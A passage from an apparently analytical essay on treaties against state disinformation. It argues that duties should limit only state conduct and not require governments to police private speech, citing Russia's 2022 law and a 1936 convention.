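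The objection that an agreement would give cover to censors applies to a different set of clauses, those that require a government to control what other people publish. Both the 1936 convention and the code of conduct had such clauses. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to spread false information about its armed forces. Under a treaty that required each party to suppress harmful falsehoods, Moscow could present that law as compliance and ask other parties to silence Russian journalists in exile. Kent's proposal carries some of this risk because it calls for every state to punish private people over undisclosed synthetic media, and an autocrat would decide whose satire broke the rule.

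The remedy is to write every duty as a limit on the state and those it pays or directs, with no duty to police anyone else's speech. Some censorship would continue, since a government can always accuse a critic of working for a foreign power, but the treaty would not give it a new excuse. If the treaty also has a panel that can make findings and a right to suspend, the narrow clauses are worth signing even with states that will probably break some of them. A broad pledge against disinformation is not worth signing, because both of the opponents' objections to it are correct.

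Democracies could also agree to the clauses among themselves before any rival joined. This would help only modestly, because the worst offenders would be absent, as they were in 1936. But if the United States had made such a pledge in 2019, and the pledge had also covered undeclared accounts, it would have forbidden the campaign in the Philippines and given the Philippine government a treaty to cite.
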